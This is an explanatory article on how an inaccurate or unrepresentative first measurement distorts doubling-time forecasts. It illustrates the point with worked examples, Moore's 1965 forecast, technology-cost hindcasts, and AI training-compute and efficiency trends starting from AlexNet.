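# Anchoring a Doubling-Time Forecast to One Early Measurement

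## How a starting point and a doubling time make a forecast

A doubling-time forecast predicts a quantity by assuming that it will keep doubling at a constant interval. Engineers have made such forecasts for the number of components on a computer chip, epidemiologists for case counts early in an outbreak, and AI researchers for the length of task a model can finish. The forecaster needs only the quantity's value on some date and a doubling time. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, so in practice the forecaster draws a line and extends it to the right.

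Such a line can be wrong in its level (how high it is at a given date) or its slope (how many doublings it gains per unit of time). The anchor is a data point that the forecaster makes the line pass through or starts the extrapolation from. It is often the earliest measurement available, and early measurements tend to be poor. A wrong or unrepresentative anchor causes anchoring error in the forecast, a statistical problem unrelated to the psychological bias of the same name.

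### The formula

In base-2 logarithms the forecast is

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + (t − t₀)/D

Here y(t) is the quantity at date t, y₀ is its value at the starting date t₀, and D is the doubling time, in the same units as t. The fraction is the number of doublings since the start. For example, a quantity with a doubling time of 6 months doubles three times in 18 months. Taking log₂ of a quantity gives the number of doublings needed to reach it from 1, so 8 becomes 3 and 16 becomes 4. Each increase of 1 on the vertical axis therefore represents a doubling, and the slope of the line is 1/D.

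The same law often appears with base e. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the cost of a technology as p(t) = p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the rate. For a growing quantity, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by μ. For a falling cost, μ is negative, and the same division without the minus sign gives the halving time.

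When t equals t₀, the fraction is zero whatever D is, so every doubling time gives a line through the starting point. Suppose a quantity measures 1 at month 0. With a doubling time of 3 months it will pass a million by month 60, and with a doubling time of 12 months it will reach 32. The measurement fits both forecasts perfectly, along with infinitely many others, including forecasts of decline. One point sets the line's level but does not determine its slope, so the doubling time has to come from a theory, a rate measured on a related quantity, or later measurements in the same series. How much a bad first point distorts the forecast depends almost entirely on which of these the forecaster used.

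### One bad reading and four lines

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 6 months for 60 months, reaching 1,024 after ten doublings. Every measurement is exact except the first, which reads 2 instead of 1. Let e be the size of that error in doublings and T the length of the record, so e = 1 and T = 60 months.

Suppose a forecaster already knows the 6-month doubling time from an independent source and draws the line through the first point, which is one doubling too high. The slope is right, but every forecast value is twice the true one, and the line reaches any given level 6 months early. In general, an anchor that is e doublings too high brings every date forward by e × D, where D is the doubling time.

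A forecaster with no independent estimate of the doubling time might draw a line from the first point to the last. The recorded values rise from 2 to 1,024, which is nine doublings in 60 months instead of ten, so the estimated doubling time is 60/9, or about 6.7 months. The line is right at month 60, where it passes through a correct measurement, but then falls steadily further behind. By month 120, the forecast is half the true value.

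The slope error of the two-point line is e/T. As a fraction of the true slope, 1/D, this error is e divided by the number of doublings in the record, or one tenth here. The same misreading causes a far larger slope error in a short record. If the series had covered only 12 months, or two doublings, the two-point line would have shown one doubling in 12 months, giving a doubling time twice the true one.

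Fitting a line to all the points sounds like the cure, and whether it is depends on a detail that is easy to overlook. Least squares chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. Some forecasters apply it while still forcing the line through the first point, perhaps because that point looks like the natural origin of the trend. Let xᵢ be the months from the anchor to point i, and zᵢ the height of that point above the anchor's recorded height, in doublings. The textbook chapter *Topics in Regression* contains a proof that the best slope for a line through a fixed origin is

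slope = Σxᵢzᵢ / Σxᵢ²

Because the anchor sits e too high, each later point sits e too low relative to it, so zᵢ = xᵢ/D − e. Substituting gives

slope = 1/D − e × (Σxᵢ / Σxᵢ²)

When many points are spread evenly over the record, the average of xᵢ is T/2 and the average of xᵢ² is T²/3. The first divided by the second is 1.5/T, so the slope error is about 1.5e/T and does not depend on the number of points. In the example, the doubling time is 7.03 months with nineteen later points and approaches about 7.1 months as the forecaster adds more.

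This is worse than the two-point line, even though the extra measurements are all correct. A line from the false anchor to a nearby point has a much larger slope error than a line to a distant one. The two-point line uses only the most distant point, where the misreading changes the slope least, and each intermediate point added to the fit lowers the slope further.

A plot of the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the line, would reveal the problem. Unlike those from an ordinary fitted line, the residuals from a line forced through a point need not sum to zero. In the example, the forced line runs above the measurements until about month 41 and below them afterwards.

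Ordinary least squares drops the requirement that the line pass through any particular point. The course notes *Lecture 20* (2015), on outliers and influential points, give its slope as the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the horizontal one. With dates on the horizontal axis and t̄ for the average date, this is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Only the first point carries an error, and it lies T/2 before the average date, so the error changes the slope's numerator by −eT/2. For n evenly spaced points, the denominator is about nT²/12. The slope error is therefore about −6e/(nT), which shrinks as n grows. Twenty points give a doubling time of about 6.2 months, and a hundred give 6.04.

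The table compares the four lines, using twenty points for both least-squares fits. The true quantity doubles for the twentieth time at month 120, reaching a little over a million.

| How the forecaster draws the line | Doubling time (months) | Forecast ÷ truth, month 60 | Forecast ÷ truth, month 120 | Forecast date of twentieth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known doubling time, pinned to first point | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | month 114 |
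| First point to last point | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | month 127 |
| Least squares forced through first point | 7.03 | 0.73 | 0.26 | month 134 |
| Ordinary least squares | 6.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 | month 122 |

The source of the doubling time affects both the size and the direction of the forecast error. An anchor that is too high makes the forecast too early if the doubling time comes from another source, but too late if it comes from a line through that anchor. So knowing that the first score was inflated isn't enough to determine which way to correct the forecast. If the first score is instead half the true value, both errors reverse direction, and the two-point line gives a doubling time of 5.5 months.

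### When the two-point line is the right one

The example favours ordinary least squares partly because the misreading at month 0 leaves no trace in later measurements. Farmer and Lafond call this kind of model trend-stationary, meaning that the quantity follows a fixed line and each measurement scatters around it independently. They prefer a random walk with drift, in which each period's value equals the previous value plus a constant plus a random shock. Shocks then accumulate, so if a technology jumps one doubling ahead of its old path, future growth starts from the new position.

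If a series follows a random walk, the sensible forecast starts at the latest observation and adds the average past change for each period ahead. The intermediate values cancel out of that average, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by the number of periods, so the forecast extends the line from the first observation to the last. *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of lecture slides on time series, notes this equivalence and calls the approach the drift method. The choice between a two-point line and ordinary least squares therefore depends on whether departures from the trend are mostly measurement errors or mostly real movements that persist. Real series usually contain both. An error in the first value damages the drift method in either case, because the method uses that value to calculate the slope.

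Farmer and Lafond also split the error of a drift forecast into two parts. For a forecast τ periods ahead the error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the shocks still to come

where μ is the true rate and μ̂ the estimated one. The part that comes from a wrong slope grows in direct proportion to the distance ahead. The shocks partly cancel one another, so their sum grows more slowly. In terms of expected squared error, the shocks contribute in proportion to τ and the slope contributes in proportion to τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes behind the estimate. The contributions are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back. Beyond that distance the slope is the main worry. A pure level error never grows at all, which is why a forecaster can live with a large level error in a long-range forecast more easily than with a modest slope error.

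### Leverage

The first point matters so much in these fits because of where it lies in time. Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. For a straight-line fit by ordinary least squares, the leverage of point i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

with the sum in the denominator running over all n points. A point at the average date has the minimum leverage, 1/n, and has no effect on the slope. Leverage rises with the square of the distance from the average date, so it is greatest at the two ends of the record. It can never exceed 1, and its average is always 2/n.

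If a recorded value changes by one doubling, the line's height at that date changes by hᵢ doublings, where hᵢ is the point's leverage. In the example with twenty evenly spaced points, the first has a leverage of 0.19, so the misreading lifts the start of the line by about a fifth of a doubling. The points nearest the middle have leverages of about 0.05. *Topics in Regression* gives a common rule of thumb that a point needs scrutiny when its leverage exceeds twice the average. That threshold is 0.2 here, just above the first point's leverage.

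The first measurement has more leverage on the fit when it is far from the others, as it often is, because few people test the first systems and many test the later ones. If one of the twenty points is at month 0 and the other nineteen are spread evenly between months 30 and 60, the leverage of the first point rises to 0.57, and the same misreading gives a doubling time of 6.5 months instead of 6.2. The number of points is therefore a poor guide to how well a fit withstands an early error when nearly all of them are recent.

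Leverage depends only on the dates, not the scores, so a forecaster can work out which points will dominate before seeing any results. *Lecture 20* notes that the leverages would be the same whatever was being measured. A correct measurement far from the rest steadies the slope more than any other point could, so high leverage is a problem only when the value is wrong. The graph tends to hide such an error because the point pulls the fitted line towards itself. With the isolated first point, an error of one full doubling leaves a gap of only 0.43 doublings between the point and the line. Forcing the line through the first point removes the gap altogether, which makes the anchor look like the best measurement on the graph even if it is wrong.

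### Errors that all points share and errors confined to early points

So far only one reading has been wrong. If instead all twenty readings in the example are double their true values, every point moves up by one doubling, and so does the line. The two-point line and both least-squares fits still recover the 6-month doubling time exactly, but the level is too high, so the forecast dates come 6 months early. Even that error disappears if the threshold of interest is also doubled, for instance because someone set it using the same faulty test.

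Epidemiologists know this pattern well because they never count every infection. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, note that constant under-reporting does not affect an exponential trend, since it multiplies every count by the same factor. *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, which analyzed the early outbreak, tested the assumption that surveillance missed a fixed share of infections. The estimated start of the outbreak moved earlier and the growth rate stayed the same, just as the level error in the example can be expressed as a shift in time.

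An error that varies over time distorts the estimated growth rate. If surveillance had intensified while the data came in, the later counts would have included a larger share of infections than the early ones, and the true growth rate would have been lower than the one calculated from the counts. Pellis and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which reporting declines and the epidemic appears to grow more slowly than it does. An error confined to the early points also changes the slope of the fitted line.

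Ordinary least squares also gives little protection when several early readings share an error. Suppose the first five of the twenty readings are twice too high and the other fifteen are correct. The fit now gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. Adding points does not help if a quarter of them still carry the error, because the estimate then rises slightly, to about 6.8 months. The 6e/(nT) result applies only when many good points dilute the influence of a single bad one.

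Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, suggests making the forecast once with a suspect outlier included and once with a modified value in its place. This check works well for a single misreading. In the original example, removing the first point restores the 6-month doubling time. With five bad readings, removing only the first barely changes the estimate, from 6.72 to 6.67 months. The check has to remove the whole early period, because a forecaster who removed one point could easily conclude that the early data are fine.

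### Why first measurements go wrong

The most obvious problem with an early forecast is that it rests on few measurements. Armstrong calls extrapolation from fewer than about five observations risky, though he admits that the general advice to use all relevant data rests more on received wisdom than on evidence. Small measurement errors can also produce large errors in a trend, because a trend is a difference between measurements. Armstrong retells an illustration by William Alonso in which the forecaster knows the current population to within one per cent and understands the process of change perfectly, yet the forecast of the change over two periods has a margin of plus or minus 37 per cent. Measurement errors matter much less when a series covers many doublings, but a young series covers few. With so little data, the choice of starting date matters too. Pellis and colleagues found that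 their straight-line estimates were highly sensitive to the fitting window, especially when numbers were small and noisy.

Early systems may also face tests that are too hard for them. According to the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of how people measure AI capability, a test item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. An item that every system fails doesn't show which of them is better. Memory researchers call this a floor effect. Scores gather at the bottom of the scale, and the review *Measuring forgetting* warns that rates of change come out too low. A floor could produce exactly the invented example, because a system whose true value is 1 will score 2 on a test that cannot register anything below 2. But a floor rarely affects only the first system. It affects every system below it, which gives the early-only pattern that ordinary least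 squares cannot dilute. Other tests err in the opposite direction and record zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the forecaster must either drop the system or invent a small value for it, and two candidate values can differ by several doublings.

The last source of error is selection. People often start a trend at a system that became famous because it did remarkably well. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in rankings of language models. A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so it reflects both ability and luck in which tasks came up. Even if each score is unbiased on its own, the highest score is likely to have benefited from good luck and tends to overstate the system's ability. Among closely matched systems, this bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. The winner would usually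 score lower on fresh tasks. This is regression to the mean, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains through exam marks. A student with an extremely high midterm mark will on average do less remarkably in the final, without having become any less able.

Retesting removes luck from the first system's score, but that system may really have been a doubling ahead of its contemporaries. In that case, its score is accurate but still too high to anchor a line meant to describe the field. Only measurements of other systems from the same period can show whether it was ahead.

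## Moore's 1965 forecast and a later test on dozens of technologies

The best-known doubling-time forecast is Gordon Moore's. He ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, when the magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. The first measurement on his graph was almost impossible to get wrong, because the device was a single transistor and so had a component count of 1.

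Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Adding components, such as transistors and resistors, spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but beyond some number, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises. This lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year.

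The article did not name the devices behind its five points. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified them from a note in Moore's handwriting that a colleague had kept for 50 years. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts, which the table compares with a line that starts at 1 in 1959 and doubles every year.

| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
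|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |

After sixteen doublings, the line reaches 65,536 in 1975. Moore gave the figure as 65,000 and wrote that the rate should hold for at least ten years, though he was less certain about the longer term. Fairchild chips had 125 components in 1966 and about 264 in 1967, very close to the line's values of 128 and 256.

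### What an exact first count was worth

An ordinary least-squares fit to the five counts gives a doubling time of 1.00 years and a forecast of about 64,000 components in 1975. Leaving out the transistor, Moore's anchor, changes the forecast only slightly, to about 68,000. But because the transistor lies three years before the next point, including it roughly halves the standard error of the slope for a given amount of scatter.

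The distance also gives the transistor a leverage of 0.81, so an error in its count would have changed the forecast substantially. If the count had been recorded as 2, the fitted forecast for 1975 would have fallen to about 17,000.

The first point in Moore's series was clearly one component, but its date was less certain because he had to choose which transistor began the series. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explains that he chose the first planar transistor, introduced in 1959, because it was the first to represent the technology used for practical integrated circuits. Fairchild had been advertising an older type since 1958. The Computer History Museum's *Photograph of chips representing the increase in bipolar integrated circuit complexity* dates the planar transistor in its picture to 1960. On a line that doubles every year, misdating a point by a year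 distorts the forecast as much as miscounting its components by a factor of two. The least-squares forecast for 1975 is about 20,000 components if the first point is at 1958 and about 276,000 if it is at 1960.

Uncertainty about a middle point affects the forecast far less. Laws says the chip that represents 1963 in the photograph has 33 components, and thinks it was a substitute for the 18-component chip on the original graph. Using 33 instead of 18 raises the 1975 forecast only to about 83,000.

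An exact measurement can also be unrepresentative. The 1959 transistor was a good anchor for component counts, but when Moore later plotted the width of the lines etched on each chip, he left the transistor out of the trend because Fairchild had not tried to make its features as fine as possible.

### What happened by 1975

The most complex chip on Moore's updated graph was a 16,384-bit memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as packets of electric charge. Moore puts it at about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten. The comparison slightly favors the forecast, which was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the memory was the most complex chip on sale. Moore had argued that the two would stay close because costs rise steeply once a chip has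 more components than the cheapest design. Even so, missing by one doubling is a very good result for a ten-year forecast based on five data points.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, explained why the yearly doubling was about to end. He split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had increased density about 32-fold. Together these account for a factor of 640, but sixteen years of yearly doubling is a factor of about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer design, which mostly removed wasted space between components. The CCD memory had almost no wasted space left, so he estimated that cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four.

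Larger chips and finer lines alone give 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to a doubling every two years and expected that pace by the end of the decade. He did not apply the new slope at once because, as Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40*, "I knew too much." He knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was developing larger CCD memories, and he thought they would sustain the old pace for a while. But radiation from the packaging material erased stored bits, so the memories never reached the market and the slope changed immediately.

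The delay made the forecast line too high without changing its later slope. Five more years of doubling every year, instead of every two years, puts the line 2.5 doublings too high, so it reaches every later milestone five years early.

Keeping the original slope would have been much worse. Yearly doubling from one component in 1959 gives 69 billion components in 1995. That year Moore was expecting the 64-megabit memory chip, which has about 67 million transistors at one per bit. The line from the exact 1959 anchor is therefore about a thousand times too high. Doubling every two years from the 32,000 components of 1975 gives 33 million, about half the chip's count. The 1959 transistor fixed the starting level and steadied the estimate of the early slope, but it gave no information about how long that slope would last.

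### Why a forecast might start at the latest point

For 1995 the better line ignores the 1959 level altogether. The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond favour also starts from the latest measurement. In symbols, it is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is that year's random shock. Given a starting value y₀ and m yearly changes, the estimated drift again depends only on the first and last values:

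μ̂ = [(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (yₘ − yₘ₋₁)] / m = (yₘ − y₀) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is then

ŷₘ₊τ = yₘ + μ̂τ

Throwing away the middle of the record seems wasteful. Suppose we know that a quantity doubles every year but are unsure of its level, and five yearly readings, measured in doublings, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The last reading is one doubling above the trend of the first four.

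If the jump was real and lasting, the quantity now stands at 5 and should reach 6 next year. The earlier readings then add no information about its current level. A forecaster who averaged all five deviations from the old line (0, 0, 0, 0 and 1) would raise the line by 0.2 and forecast 5.2, which is 0.8 doublings too low.

If the last reading was a measurement error, the quantity is at 4 and should reach 5. Starting from the latest point gives 6, one doubling too high, while averaging still gives 5.2, only 0.2 too high. In this case, each reading measures the same line with an independent error, and averaging errors of similar size divides the typical error by the square root of the number of readings.

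The five readings are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which forecast is right. Later readings can, because a real jump persists, unlike a measurement error. Across many series and years, the size of past forecast errors shows which kind of deviation is more common.

### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost or price records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and household appliances. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and many series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. Costs changed at very different rates. Transistor costs halved about every 1.4 years, while the cost of neoprene rubber halved about every 33 years.

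The test used only the 53 technologies whose improvement was statistically significant, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The filter relied on each technology's whole record, including the years the method then had to forecast, and it removed cases such as crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

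The researchers tested the method by hindcasting, which means using data up to a past date to forecast later years whose outcomes are already known. For each technology, they took six consecutive yearly values, calculated the drift from the five changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward one year at a time and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Long series supplied far more forecasts than short ones, with the 79-year record for milk accounting for 1,270. Neither weighting every technology equally nor dropping half of them at random changed the results qualitatively.

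Yearly costs fluctuate far more for some technologies than for others. To compare them, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by K̂, the estimated standard deviation of that technology's yearly changes. If the random walk is right, the average squared value of the result should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The terms in the second bracket represent the accumulated shocks and the error in the slope. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in K̂, which is also estimated from only m changes. With five changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 200 for one twenty years ahead. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the typical twenty-year error is about 14 times the typical yearly fluctuation. With sixteen changes, it falls to about 7 times.

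The hindcast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They shrank as the record lengthened from four changes to sixteen, the longest that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. Old data therefore helped, which is a reason to keep an early first measurement if it is comparable with the later ones.

Applied to Moore's first and last counts, the random-walk method gives a slope of 0.98 doublings a year and a forecast of about 50,000 components for 1975. The scatter of his five points implies a typical ten-year error of about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5 in either direction. The actual count of 32,000 is well inside that range. For 1995, the typical error grows to about 3.5 doublings, but the forecast misses by nine doublings.

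### Shocks that keep going

The formula got the growth of the errors right but not their size. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the plain random walk predicts. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock affect the following year as well:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that returns this year. In the example with readings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, suppose the first four lie exactly on the trend, so the last contains a shock of 1. The expected value for next year is then 6 + θ.

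When θ is −1, the shock disappears a year later and the expected value is 5. This is the measurement-error case, with independent scatter around a fixed line. When θ is 0, the whole shock lasts and the expected value is 6, as in the plain random walk. When θ is between −1 and 0, part of each shock lasts and part disappears. One might expect real cost records to fall in this range, since they all contain some measurement error.

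The value that best matched the hindcast errors was 0.63, whereas a plain random walk would give zero and measurement error would give a negative value. A technology that had an unusually good year tended to improve faster than average the next year too, so the expected value in the example becomes 6.63. Averaging all the points to estimate the current level would therefore do even worse here than under a plain random walk.

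The evidence that θ is positive is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gives about 0.25, which is too low to explain the size of the errors. The individual estimates are poor because the series are short, and eight of the 53 were at or near the limits of −1 and 1. Some of the correlation may come from the way people record costs. Many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk produces a θ of about 0.27 even if the underlying shocks are independent.

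Farmer and Lafond used the correlation to widen the range around their forecasts but not to change the central forecast. Including θ there reduced the errors by only a few per cent. For long records and long horizons, the correlation multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), an approximation that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derive in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* With θ at 0.63, this factor is 1.9, close to the gap that the plain random walk left. After this adjustment, the nine-doubling miss for 1995 is about twice the typical error instead of more than two and a half times. A miss of that size could occasionally happen with a constant drift, though Moore had identified a physical reason for the drift to change.

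### The first year still matters

Solar panels show how much the method still depends on its first point. Farmer and Lafond measured the drift over 33 yearly changes ending in 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year, halving roughly every 7 years. At that rate, it would reach about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They estimated about a 5 per cent chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

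They also quote a price from 1956, equivalent to about $1,910 per watt in 2013 dollars. Measuring the drift from that point instead gives a halving time of about 5 years and a 2030 price of about $0.08. Both calculations start from the same 2013 price, so the difference comes entirely from the slope. Starting the forecast at the latest price means the early price no longer sets its level, but the early price is still one of the two points that determine the slope. The 1956 price may be accurate and still describe a different market, because solar panels had not yet found a practical use.

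### Later tests

Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies to see whether production figures would improve the forecasts. They used the experience curve, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It did only slightly better than the random walk with drift, even when given the true future production figures. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly and exponentially, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date. Their statistical checks also generally favoured a model with accumulating shocks over one with a fixed relationship between cost and production. Because the two studies use nearly the same data, the second is more a check on the first than an independent replication.

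Tests on other data are harder to interpret. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation methods, describes a test that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for the next four years fell within the predicted range. But a four-year forecast from 44 years of data is an easy test of the slope. Error in the estimated slope would account for less than a tenth of the expected squared forecast error under Farmer and Lafond's formula.

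The review also covers a 2021 comparison by Meng, Way, Verdolini and Díaz Anadón of expert forecasts and data-driven models for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond had found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Since the forecasts erred in opposite directions for the two sets of technologies, neither result justifies making every extrapolated line steeper or shallower.

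## AlexNet as the first point for training compute and algorithmic efficiency

AlexNet is a neural network that researchers at the University of Toronto built for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It beat the older methods by a wide margin and set off a wave of interest in neural networks. Two well-known trend lines start from it. The first tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The second tracks algorithmic efficiency, measured by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. AlexNet was a good first point for the compute line but a much more troublesome one for the efficiency line.

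### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Along the best-fit line, compute doubled every 3.4 months. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017.

Those two systems alone nearly reproduce the headline doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and the two publication dates are about 60.6 months apart, which gives one doubling every 3.3 months.

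The agreement is partly luck. OpenAI's post gives or implies a compute figure for 12 of the 15 systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects such estimates, lists two more, and the last can be calculated from a ratio in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). An ordinary least-squares fit to these 15 values again gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. But AlexNet used about 13 times as much compute as the fitted line gives for its date, and AlphaGo Zero about 16 times as much. Because these factors are similar, the line joining the two systems is nearly parallel to the fitted one. If AlphaGo Zero had been on the fitted line, the two-point doubling time would have been 4.3 months.

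The estimate of AlexNet's training compute is solid. OpenAI calculated it from the hardware (two graphics processors running for five to six days at an assumed third of their top speed) and by counting the operations in the network. The two results differ by about 7 per cent. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, but even a twofold error in AlexNet's compute would change the two-point doubling time by only 0.2 months, because the record covers so many doublings.

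The last point, AlphaGo Zero, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* put it above 10²³ operations, in line with OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, over a hundred times less, without an explanation for the change. With that value, the rise from AlexNet is about 1,400-fold and the two-point doubling time is 5.8 months. The doubling time fitted to 15 systems changes less. It lengthens to 4.4 months with the table's current figures for both AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, whose figure also fell sharply.

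Using AlphaGo Zero as the first point has also caused problems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled because the language model GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A line between the two models gives a doubling time of four and a half years on those figures, but 3.5 months on Epoch AI's current figures.

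### More systems and a longer record

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 onwards. They split their data at AlphaZero, the last system in OpenAI's set, to find out why OpenAI's doubling time was shorter.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
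| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |

Doubling the number of systems in OpenAI's window therefore changed the estimated doubling time very little. Using a longer record changed it more, partly because growth slowed and partly because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much. That drop of more than four doublings flattens a single line fitted to the whole period, so its doubling time is longer than for either half.

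The drop probably reflects which systems were in the data. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest projects, starting with the AlphaGo family in late 2015, as a separate trend two to three orders of magnitude above the rest, doubling about every 10 months, though they are not confident in the distinction. Removing the large systems reduces the drop to about fivefold, and the remaining systems still show a longer doubling time overall (5.7 months) than in either half (4.5 and 4.2).

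Starting at AlexNet rather than in 2010 makes almost no difference to the estimated doubling time of training compute, which is 5.7 months from AlexNet and 5.6 months from 2010. Sevilla and colleagues argue that deep learning was under way by 2010, since researchers were already training large networks on graphics processors and beating older methods with them. Starting much earlier would lengthen the estimate, because compute doubled only about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010.

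Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months. For 428 notable models of all kinds from 2010 to September 2025, its regression gives 4.7-fold growth a year, a doubling every 5.4 months, though the headline above the regression gives 4.4-fold.

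AlexNet is also a sound anchor over the longer run. Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, has the largest training run in Epoch AI's table, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 30 doublings above AlexNet in 153 months, or one every 5.1 months. Extrapolating from AlexNet with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given a figure about 35,000 times too high by then. The error came from the slope of the first five years, not the starting level. OpenAI did warn that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

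Some of the change in slope seems to have been real. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, found that compute growth among models in the top ten at release slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Growth may have been faster before then because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. But the size of the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, are counted. Epoch AI left them out, and including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year.

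Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, because they started well below the largest systems in other fields and caught up. After they caught up around mid-2020, growth in the top ten slowed to about fivefold a year. A forecaster who started a trend line at an early language model would have mistaken this catch-up for long-run growth.

### What the 44-fold efficiency gain measures

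With training compute, AlexNet is one data point among many. In Hernandez and Brown's efficiency measurements, it also defines what is being measured. They asked how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which in their own training run was 79.1 per cent on a test that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. The efficiency gain is

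gain = C₀(A₀) / C₁(A₀)

where A₀ is the baseline system's accuracy, C₀ is the compute the baseline used to reach it, and C₁ is the compute the newer system used. Compute here is operations per image, times images per pass through the training data, times the number of passes.

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 networks, six of which, including AlexNet, set the record for least compute at some point. The last to do so was EfficientNet-b0 in 2019, which needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They put the halving time at 16 months, while the first and last points alone give about 15 months.

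Most of the 44-fold gain came from shorter training. EfficientNet-b0 used about half as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it reached the target in 4 passes instead of 90. Training AlexNet for 90 passes was partly a choice. Hernandez and Brown note that it had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes, and that stopping there would have cut the gain to about 30-fold. That change alone would lengthen the two-point halving time from 15 to 17 months. The comparison counts all of AlexNet's training, including the slow final stretch, but counts later networks' training only until they pass the target.

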